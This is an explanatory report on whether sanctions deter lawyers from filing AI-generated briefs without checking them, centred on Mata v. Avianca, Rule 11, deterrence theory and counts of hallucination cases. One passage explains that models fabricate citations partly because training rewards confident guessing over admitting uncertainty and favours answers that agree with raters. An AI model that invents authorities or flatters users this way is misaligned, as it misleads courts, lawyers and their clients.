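# Do Professional Sanctions Deter Unverified AI Output? Evidence from Courts and Other Professions

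## Fabricated citations and the duty to check them

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawyers have used chatbots for research and drafting, and some have filed the output without checking it. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. In a court filing, the result is often a fabricated authority, which is a cited case, quotation or other legal source that does not exist. Courts have responded with fines and suspensions, and the bodies that license lawyers have also disciplined them. The number of recorded cases has still grown every year, but it is unclear whether this means the penalties have failed. Much of the debate goes back to an injury claim in New York.

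### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz had only practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and took it for a sort of super search engine. Its first answer discussed the law in general terms and cited no cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

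Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca looked it over for flow and grammar but read none of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. The judge could not find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

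The lawyers then made things much worse. LoDuca got more time by claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a wrongful-death claim, turns into a different man's complaint that an airline refused to let him board, and breaks off without a conclusion. Schwartz had already searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it, but the affidavit did not mention this. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions.

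Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. Schwartz knew enough to see that *Varghese* probably did not exist and avoided confirming it. The law can treat such conscious avoidance as equivalent to knowledge, whereas poor research alone would, on this analysis, have been only unreasonable. Schwartz also told the court that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca signed the brief without any inquiry, swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and lied about the vacation. The judge remarked that the record would have looked quite different if the two had admitted the truth in March or April.

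The two lawyers and their firm jointly owed a $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, enclosing the sanctions order. Avianca did not ask for its legal fees and received none.

### Why a language model invents cases

Schwartz told the court that it had never occurred to him that a website could make up a case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model can. A model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. It rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

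Their mathematical argument compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Roughly,

$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements},$$

so where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones. For arbitrary facts this yields a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

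A model easily learns the form of a legal citation because it is extremely regular (two parties, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page, a court, a year). But no pattern determines which decision sits at page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, and the training text may hardly ever mention an obscure decision. One would therefore expect some citations to look perfect but point to the wrong decision or to none. The citation ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belongs to an unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*.

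Later training is supposed to reduce such errors but only partly does. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests by which developers measure progress. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also attributes errors to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. That may have mattered in Schwartz's case, since he asked for decisions that favoured his side, although nobody has shown that it did. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Errors can therefore be reduced further, though probably not to zero.

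Legal research tools that connect a model to a real case database can still hallucinate. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), put their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. Those products have since changed, so the figures should not be applied to today's tools, but lawyers still need to check citations whichever product they use.

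### Invented cases, false quotations and misused cases

According to UNC Law Library, courts tend to recognise two plain errors, fake cases and fake quotations from real cases, and a trickier third kind, real cases that do not support the point for which they are cited. The publisher Lexis, which now attaches warnings to court opinions that discuss such material, divides fake cases into those with a wholly fictional citation and those that attach a fictional name to the citation of a real, unrelated decision.

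Mata's lawyers made all of these errors in one dispute. *Varghese* was an invented case, and its text contained further errors of every type. It attributed a passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the passage. It also cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, for a point about bankruptcy. Among the genuine authorities in the brief itself, Castel found only one that supported the point at issue and another that did so in part.

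Verification means checking that each cited source exists, is quoted correctly and supports the point it is cited for. Anyone with access to a database can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but checking that it supports the argument requires reading it, which is the work the chatbot seemed to save. Misuse of a real case is also the hardest error to punish, because lawyers overstated what precedents support long before they had AI, and courts do not penalise a statement of law merely for being incorrect.

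### Who can punish, and under what power

The main rule in federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose current wording dates from 2007. Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading, motion or other paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. State courts have similar rules, and Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* is almost identical on this point.

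No clause of Rule 11 specifically addresses whether cited cases exist. Castel applied the rule to fake cases by reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law. In May 2026 Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed in *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* adding a certification to the rule that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". The proposal was partly meant to save judges from writing more standing orders (general instructions for all cases before a judge) on AI.

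A Rule 11 sanction can begin with a motion from the opposing side or an order from the judge. The opposing side must first serve its motion on the lawyer concerned, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A lawyer who drops the fake cases in that time is safe from the motion. A judge acting without a motion orders the lawyer to show cause why the conduct did not break the rule, and the lawyer gets no 21-day grace period. In the federal courts of New York and its neighbours, a judge acting without a motion must find subjective bad faith, while unreasonable conduct is enough on an opponent's motion. A judge who acts without a motion can order a penalty payable to the court but cannot award the opponent its fees, and cannot impose any monetary penalty if the parties settled before the show-cause order.

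Because of these limits, some legal scholars doubt that the rule suits the problem. Alberto Rodriguez's *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026) proposes abolishing the 21-day grace period for hallucinated material and the bad-faith test. Another critic, Jessica Gunder, predicted in 2024 that courts would punish only lawyers who knowingly made false statements or ignored obvious facts. Her prediction now looks too pessimistic, since Rodriguez reports that many federal judges have sanctioned lawyers for unintentionally relying on fake cases.

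People other than the one who typed the prompt can also be held responsible. A firm shares liability for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances, and LoDuca's signature made him answerable for research he had not done. But judges do use discretion. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a November 2026 Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility.

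Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their own proceedings. Judges can use it only against bad faith, and the Supreme Court has told them to use it with restraint. Castel invoked it in case Rule 11 was not enough. It is useful mainly for misconduct that Rule 11 does not cover, such as in the exchange of evidence before trial.

Professional discipline is separate and can be much more serious for a lawyer. State bars and the courts that supervise them can reprimand lawyers, suspend them or take away their licences. New York's conduct rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or to leave one uncorrected, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing duties to generative AI. Discipline in one jurisdiction can also lead to discipline in another. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane,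 2026), the federal Board of Immigration Appeals barred a lawyer from the immigration courts for six months because a federal appeals court had already suspended him over a brief with AI hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI.

Sethi, like Schwartz and LoDuca, made matters worse by lying. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson in November for dishonesty about four hallucinated cases, among other violations. If courts punish lying about fabricated citations most heavily, lawyers may learn to admit their errors quickly but still not check their citations before filing.

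Finally, a client can sue for malpractice, but this is probably a weak threat in most of these cases because the client generally has to show that competent work would have produced a better result. Mata's claim failed because it was filed too late, and he would have had to show that honest research could have saved it. The Ohio case gives some idea of how much a lawyer can owe, since Wilson faces more than $647,000 in judgments. These cover neglected clients and incompetent representation as well as false statements to courts, so the total doesn't show what the four fake citations alone cost.

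Much of this system does not apply to pro se litigants, people who represent themselves in court without a lawyer. Rule 11 binds them too, and a judge can fine them or strike their filings, but they have no licence to lose and no bar can discipline them. According to UNC Law Library, they account for about 60% of the American cases on the best-known public list. Courts can still threaten to end their lawsuits. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges did so in June 2026, when they required both lawyers and pro se litigants to verify AI output or risk sanctions that end the case.

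### What it would mean for the penalties to work

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter repetition by the offender or similar conduct by others. In criminology, specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the later conduct of the person punished. General deterrence is the effect of punishment, or the threat of it, on people who have not been punished. Castel thought Mata's lawyers were unlikely to offend again, given their embarrassment and the publicity, so any deterrent effect of the $5,000 sanction had to be mostly on other lawyers.

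In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. By the time he wrote, the Charlotin database, researcher Damien Charlotin's public list of court decisions addressing AI-hallucinated material in filings, had reached 116 cases. Rodriguez infers from the growing number of cases that the present rule does not deter well enough.

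That inference is too quick. Penalties work, in the sense that matters here, if the rate of unverified filings is lower than it would be without them. The number of recorded cases depends on several other things as well:

$$C = N \times u \times h \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $u$ the share that are not verified, $h$ the chance that an unverified filing contains a hallucination, and $d$ the chance that somebody notices the hallucination and a court records it. Deterrence acts mainly on $u$. If $N$ grows tenfold while the threat of sanctions halves $u$, and $h$ and $d$ stay constant, recorded cases still increase fivefold. $N$ has grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms were using generative AI at work for at least one purpose, only a few years after the tools reached the public.

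The same arithmetic doesn't show that the penalties are working either. A rising $C$ is just as compatible with an unchanged unverified share, and even a falling $C$ could come from better models, which lower $h$ while lawyers check as little as before. No list includes a lawyer whose unverified output happens to cite real cases. Evidence on general deterrence therefore has to come from comparing places or periods where the threat differed and other things were roughly alike. Specific deterrence is simpler to study, at least in principle, because researchers can follow the people whom courts have punished and see whether they reoffend.

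## What deterrence theory predicts

Sanctions can lower the share of unverified filings only by changing what lawyers do before they file. In a simple economic model, people decide whether to break a rule by comparing what they gain with what they can expect to lose. The model yields fairly definite predictions about fabricated citations, but it has an obvious weakness, because many of the lawyers involved do not seem to have made any such comparison.

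### Expected penalties and the cost of care

Most versions of this account go back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an article that the economist published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if it promises them more than they could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Offenders have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. The theory was meant to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. An offender's expected utility, or average satisfaction over the possible outcomes, is

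$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the gain from the offence, $p$ the probability of conviction, $f$ the punishment converted into money, and $U$ the satisfaction that a given amount of money brings. For somebody indifferent to risk, this comes down to comparing the gain with the expected penalty, $p \times f$.

If only the probability of a fine multiplied by its size mattered, a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine would deter as much as a certain fine of $500. Becker pointed out that a government would then do best to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, because catching people is expensive and fining them is cheap. Courts have a similar incentive, because checking every citation in every brief takes far more work than punishing one lawyer severely to deter the others.

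Most fabricated citations look more like accidents than thefts, and for accidents there is a closely related model by the legal economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives that two liability rules give people to take care. Somebody who spends $x$ on precautions has an accident with probability $q(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises, and the accident does harm $H$. A person who must pay for every accident will choose the $x$ that minimises

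$$x + q(x)H.$$

Under a negligence rule, people pay for an accident only if they took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the same $x$ that minimises the total, they will take that much care, because that care costs them less than paying for accidents. Under either rule, people take a precaution when it costs less than the expected liability it removes.

Rule 11's requirement of a reasonable inquiry works rather like a negligence standard. But in Shavell's basic model, the injurer is always found and pays for the whole harm. Many fabrications presumably go unnoticed, and lawyers who are caught often pay for only part of the harm, as when Avianca recovered none of its legal fees. The theory therefore predicts that lawyers will check too little, even if they all calculate their own interests perfectly.

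### A worked example

Suppose that a lawyer has drafted a brief with AI and has to decide whether to check it. Three of the inputs here are invented: a full check costs $900 of the lawyer's time, an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fabrication, and there is a 30% chance that somebody notices the fabrication. The other two come from recorded US cases involving lawyers, about 27% of which carry a money figure, with a median of $3,000. The expected payment for filing without a check is

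$$0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.27 \times \$3{,}000 \approx \$49.$$

So the lawyer saves $900 by risking $49, and on these numbers a lawyer who cared only about court-ordered payments would never check. Checking pays only if detection also costs the lawyer something else, such as clients, the trust of judges or the licence. The break-even point is where

$$0.20 \times 0.30 \times (0.27 \times \$3{,}000 + \text{other losses}) = \$900,$$

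which puts the other losses at about $14,200 per detected case. For a lawyer who bills $400 an hour (also invented) that is roughly 36 hours of lost work. Losing one good client could cost that much, and a six-month suspension would cost far more. On the other hand, a lawyer whose clients never hear about the sanction might lose very little. The answer therefore turns mostly on the least well-known quantity in the calculation.

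Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Other losses needed per detected case |
|---|---|
| No change | $14,200 |
| Median payment is $9,000 | $12,600 |
| Every detected lawyer pays $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance that somebody notices is 90% | $4,200 |
| Chance that somebody notices is 10% | $44,200 |
| Chance of a fabrication is 5% | $59,200 |
| Check costs $100 | $860 |

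Tripling the fine barely matters, but tripling the chance of detection cuts the required loss by more than two-thirds, because detection triggers all the other losses along with the fine. Cheaper checking helps even more, though a $100 check would probably confirm only that the cases exist. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of AI models as citation checkers, warns that such a shallow review may miss the errors the study identified.

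The row for a 5% chance of fabrication is less reassuring. As models improve, an unchecked brief becomes less likely to contain a fabrication, so each lawyer has less reason to check. How far this has happened is uncertain. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated legal citations.

The median payment also understates the threat, because a few very large awards pull the average up. The individual penalties that Rodriguez lists run from $250 to $7,500. Even if every detected lawyer paid $7,500, the expected payment would be only $450 per unchecked brief. But in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* a Florida federal court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $85,567.75 in fees and costs. If that were the normal result, the expected payment would exceed $5,000, and checking would be worth the cost even if sanctions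 did not harm a lawyer's reputation.

The prediction also depends on who bears the $900. A lawyer who charges by the hour may be able to bill the client for the check, while a lawyer on a fixed fee does it unpaid. The theory would therefore predict more skipped checks in fixed-fee work, other things being equal.

A more optimistic conclusion comes from Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. In Cao's model people verify a piece of work when

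$$g \cdot \Delta q \gtrsim c_v,$$

where $g$ is how reliably an inspection can tell good work from bad, $\Delta q$ is what is at stake in telling them apart, and $c_v$ is the cost of inspecting. Cao argues that sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation keep the stakes in law high enough, and that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more. That could be true, since the other losses may well exceed $14,200 for many lawyers. But the legal evidence Cao cites is a court's sanctions and a standing order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. These show that courts have made threats, and they contain no data on how lawyers responded.

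### Certainty, severity and speed

Becker reported a common belief among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment deters more than its size. In his model, this is true only for people who like risk. For people who dislike risk, a given percentage increase in the punishment deters more than the same percentage increase in its probability. Becker therefore inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. That seems an odd thing to assume about lawyers, so if probability matters more for them too, the reason is probably something other than a liking for risk.

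The data do favour certainty. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, restates the conclusions of his influential 2013 review of research on crime, and he refines the old belief: what deters is the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows. Some of the best studies he describes tested severity:

- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent deterrent effect.
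- In Florida, offending did not drop noticeably at 18, the age at which people start to face adult courts and heavier punishment.
- In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. Nagin calls this effect small, and the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

A randomised trial found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines, an effect the researchers called the "miracle of the cells". Nagin notes that certainty still needs an unpleasant consequence, but the consequence does not have to be draconian. He reads the evidence as showing diminishing returns, so that adding to an already long sentence deters little or nothing. If fines on lawyers follow the same pattern, imposing any sanction at all should deter more than raising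 a fine from $3,000 to $9,000.

Nagin's explanation for why certainty matters also fits lawyers better than the explanation that offenders like risk. An arrest alone can lose people the respect of friends and family and damage their economic standing, whatever the sentence. This informal harm can far exceed the formal punishment. A lawyer named in a published order about invented cases is in a similar position, and the size of the fine may make little difference to the embarrassment. However, all of this evidence concerns crime and unpaid fines, mostly with jail as the threat, so it is not a good basis for predicting the size of the effect in a profession whose members have different incomes, habits and things to lose.

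Another reason severity does little, according to the US Office of Justice Programs, is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Lawyers can find out more easily, but a lawyer who has read about a few spectacular cases may not know what courts usually order or how often anyone gets caught.

Researchers know much less about the speed of punishment, which Nagin says has received far less attention, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin adds that even the theory is ambiguous, because people gain by postponing a fine but may rationally want to get another kind of punishment over with. A review published by NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks speed between certainty and severity in importance. A quick response may also reach lawyers before they file their next unchecked brief.

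In court, the certainty of detection depends largely on the opposing side, which has a reason to look for errors but does not always find them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court refused to make the offending lawyer pay opposing counsel, who had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* recounts that opposing counsel seem to have learned of the problem only from the court's order to show cause. Such refusals give other lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, which could raise the chance of detection without more work for the court.

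Software could also raise the chance of detection. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the best system for detecting hallucinated citations had an F1 score of 68.8%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. All the systems had the most trouble detecting when a brief misrepresented what a source says. The same tools would make checking easier for the lawyer who files the brief, and the worked example suggests that this might do more good than catching the lawyer afterwards.

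### Lawyers who do not calculate

Becker's approach requires people to have some belief about the risk, though he denied that it requires perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. A lawyer who has never heard of hallucination puts the chance of a fabricated case at zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large the fine. Steven Schwartz said he was in this position when he first used ChatGPT for Mata's claim. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they didn't know AI could fabricate, or thought it was equivalent to a curated database such as Westlaw. They had an obvious motive to say so, but the claim was often believable in 2023.

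News of a sanction can reduce ignorance even if the sanction frightens nobody, and a warning from the bar or the software might do the same. After several years of publicity, ignorance should therefore have become rare among lawyers. If the number of unverified filings per AI user has not fallen much, ignorance was probably not their main cause.

Overconfidence is harder to correct. An overconfident lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases but thinks that a specialised legal tool does not, or that this particular brief looks all right. Suppose the lawyer in the worked example puts the chance of a fabrication at 1% when it is really 20%. Being caught would then have to cost the lawyer $300,000 in total before checking seemed worthwhile, and no plausible increase in fines would raise the total that high.

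Experience makes the problem worse, because ten filings without trouble may well persuade a lawyer that the tool is reliable. With the example's true figures, 94% of unchecked briefs cause no trouble, so a lawyer who files ten has about a 54% chance of having no trouble with any of them.

Lawyers might be less overconfident if they knew how often a given tool fails at a given task, but they mostly lack that evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that without measured failure rates, a lawyer must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience is a poor guide because a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. A reminder at filing, such as a form certifying that somebody has checked the citations, might also reduce overconfidence. But the paper notes that a certificate only indicates that a review took place, not that it was effective.

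Some lawyers place too much trust in a colleague rather than in a machine. In *United States v. Cohen*, which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer filed three fake cases from his client, Michael Cohen. The lawyer assumed that another attorney working for Cohen had found them. Fear of a fine is unlikely to make a lawyer check cases he doesn't doubt, but a firm rule that whoever signs a filing must open every case it cites would have caught the error.

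Becker's model best fits lawyers who knowingly take a risk, such as those who suspect that a citation is false, or know that nobody has checked it, but file anyway because the deadline is close. These lawyers should be less likely to file unverified citations if detection were more likely, if they would lose more when caught, or if checking were easier. A lawyer can go from not knowing about the risk to knowingly taking it within one case, as Schwartz did after he failed to find *Varghese*.

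Deterrence theory can apply even to careless people, because someone may have set their habits deliberately. An exhausted associate finishing a brief at midnight doesn't weigh the risk of sanctions, but the firm, which normally shares liability, can decide months earlier to require a citation check for every brief. Shavell's model describes the firm's decision about how much care to take quite well. Solo practitioners have no such employer, so on this argument sanctions should work less well on them.

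### When nobody knows how much checking is enough

Even a lawyer who wants to comply may not know what compliance requires. *From Process to Evidence* reports that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on" the tool's results. It is hard to predict what a particular judge would accept as reasonable.

The standard analysis of this problem is by Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. They let $x$ be the amount of risk a person takes, $L(x)$ the harm it can be expected to cause others, and $F(x)$ the probability that a court will find that $x$ was too much. At the level of risk that is best for society, $x^*$, the person's gain from taking slightly more risk is

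$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*).$$

Here $L'$ is the extra harm from slightly more risk, and $F'$ is how much that extra risk raises the chance of liability. The term before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, which encourages too little care. The term after it reflects how a little more care lowers the chance of having to pay at all, which encourages too much care. Either term can be larger, so a vague standard may lead lawyers to check too little or too much.

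Professionals are most likely to over-check when a slight breach brings a heavy penalty and extra care noticeably reduces the chance of liability. A prominent lawyer who would face humiliating headlines over one fake citation might refuse to use AI at all, which is also a loss if the tools are useful. A test that punishes only bad faith has the opposite effect, because extra care gives no added protection to honest lawyers, who are safe even if they are very sloppy.

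Rodriguez shows that American federal courts apply different standards when a judge raises sanctions without a motion. Most appeals circuits ask what a reasonable attorney would have done. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh require conduct "akin to contempt", and only the Second, which covers New York, uses the bad-faith test applied in *Mata*. In *Cohen*, the judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction. If lawyers know these rules and act on them, careless filings should be more common in the Second Circuit. The difference may be small, because the test does not apply when an opponent moves for sanctions, and lawyers deciding whether to look up a case are probably not thinking about how circuits differ.

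Calfee and Craswell also show that a popular remedy for rare detection, dividing the harm by the probability of punishment, gives the right penalty only in special cases. Where extra care lowers the chance of liability, the best multiplier is smaller than this formula implies and may even be less than one. In the worked example, only about 8% of fabrications lead to a payment, so the formula would set the penalty at about twelve times the harm. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the defendants' lawyers put their fees and costs from fabricated and misquoted authorities at $23,495.90, which would become a penalty of about $290,000. Judges would be reluctant to order such sums, and Becker thought that courts might refuse to convict when punishments were too harsh.

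A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that lower legal uncertainty tends to make people take more compliant positions. On that view, a plain requirement that every cited authority exist, like the one Barksdale proposed, should improve compliance somewhat even if it adds nothing to the penalty.

### Fines as prices

A well-known field experiment suggests that a small fine may not reduce the behaviour it punishes, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as controls. Parents who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child,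 about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the counting continued until week 20.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four control centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| With the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

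Lateness doubled and did not come back down. Uncertain detection cannot explain this, since the parents knew that the staff would notice. Gneezy and Rustichini think that parents inferred from the small fine that the owner was lenient and that nothing worse would follow. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might have excluded their child. Removing the fine did not bring that uncertainty back.

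Something similar may have happened with lawyers. In early 2023 they did not know what a court would do about invented cases, and might have feared losing their licences. Then they learned that the court in *Mata* had imposed a penalty of $5,000. A firm that saves $900 on every brief could treat an occasional sanction of that size as a business expense.

But the comparison has limits. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that fines always have this effect, and they expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. A sanctions order is also a public finding of misconduct against a named lawyer, which a day-care bill is not. Suspension remains possible as well, so lawyers cannot infer from one judge's modest fine how severe the penalty could get. A French city that later fined late parents did not see the increase found in Haifa. It had justified the fine by explaining the trouble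 lateness caused staff, linked its size to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept exclusion as a last resort. For courts, this suggests that small fines are most likely to backfire when they look like the whole penalty.

### When checking uses up the time saved

The $900 in the worked example is a cost of using AI properly, and it may be large enough to remove the reason for using AI. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency creates a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an early version of the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, described much the same dilemma, in which lawyers either check every proposition and citation and lose the promised savings, or skip the checks and neglect their duties of competence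 and supervision.

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, presents the idea as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that he has no time-and-motion data to support it. The reply also argues that lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors and experts, that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting with a blank page, and that many litigators did not read the cases they cited even before AI. A commenter answered that invented cases are a new kind of burden, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a decision that does not exist. *Is this Citation on Point?* cites earlier research in which AI tools improved lawyers' productivity when used judiciously and under supervision, so the paradox probably does not hold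 for every task.

A lawyer using AI can now skip checking and still have a finished brief, which matters far more for deterrence than whether the duty to check is new. In traditional research, lawyers usually found a case by reading at least part of it, whereas a chatbot supplies the citation and the argument together. Suppose that AI saves $1,200 of drafting time on a brief (another invented figure). A lawyer who spends $900 on checking keeps $300 of that saving, while one who doesn't check keeps all of it. If checking costs $1,200, a lawyer who checks gains nothing from AI, so one who takes the threat of sanctions seriously may as well stop using it.

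Sanctions could therefore reduce both the number of AI-assisted filings and the share that nobody verifies. Yet many lawyers have adopted AI. Either checking is less burdensome than Yuvaraj supposes, or they use AI mainly for work that never reaches a court, or many of them are not checking.

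## What the counts of court decisions show

Nobody has directly measured how often lawyers file AI output without checking it. The closest substitute is the Charlotin database's count of court decisions. That count grew very fast in 2025 and has risen more steadily since, but it is only an indirect measure of lawyers' behavior.

### How Charlotin builds the list

Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court records are easier to get there. He collected the 2023 and 2024 decisions retrospectively, so the counts for those years may be low partly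 because he could no longer find some decisions.

Charlotin lists a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and calls this a judgment call.

The early entries on Charlotin's page cover a wide range of cases. An appeal court in Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, but it suggested only that he may have had help from a program like ChatGPT. A Brazilian court fined a lawyer for a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT, which is not a fabricated authority. An entry from Manchester rests on a press report, and Charlotin notes that there may have been no formal decision.

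An entry doesn't have to involve a penalty either. The database includes warnings, admonishments and orders to show cause, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and downloaded the underlying file on October 12, 2026. Only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers are marked as including a professional sanction.

The list leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, those that an opponent noticed but did not raise, and those that a judge did not mention. It also leaves out decisions that Charlotin never came across. He acknowledges that he does not track the wider universe of fake citations.

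### Fast growth, then a plateau

On October 12 the database held 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them from the US. Pro se litigants accounted for 885 of the US cases. Vaquill's yearly counts of US cases involving a lawyer are as follows.

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by November 23. Other countries have smaller lists, such as a British one that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

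The US lawyer entries averaged about 17 a month in 2025 and 39 a month in 2026, a 2.25-fold rise. But these averages do not show when the rise happened, and most of it could have come before the end of 2025. Snapshots of the worldwide total give a better idea of the timing. The earliest total in this table comes from eDiscovery Today's *The Kitchen Sink for November 21, 2025* (2025), and the later ones come from Charlotin's page, Vaquill and Robert.

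| Date | Cases listed | Cases added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | 575 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Charlotin added cases at the same average pace in the six months after November 2025 as in the following five months. In early April 2026, however, he said in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that the rate was still increasing. By November he was describing a fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

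Some of that fall probably reflects decisions that haven't been added to the list yet. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) gave the total in January as only 719, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older decisions later. The same thing happened in the spring. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, about 1,630 of the decisions now on the list date from May 17 or earlier, but the list held 1,455 on that day, about 175 fewer.

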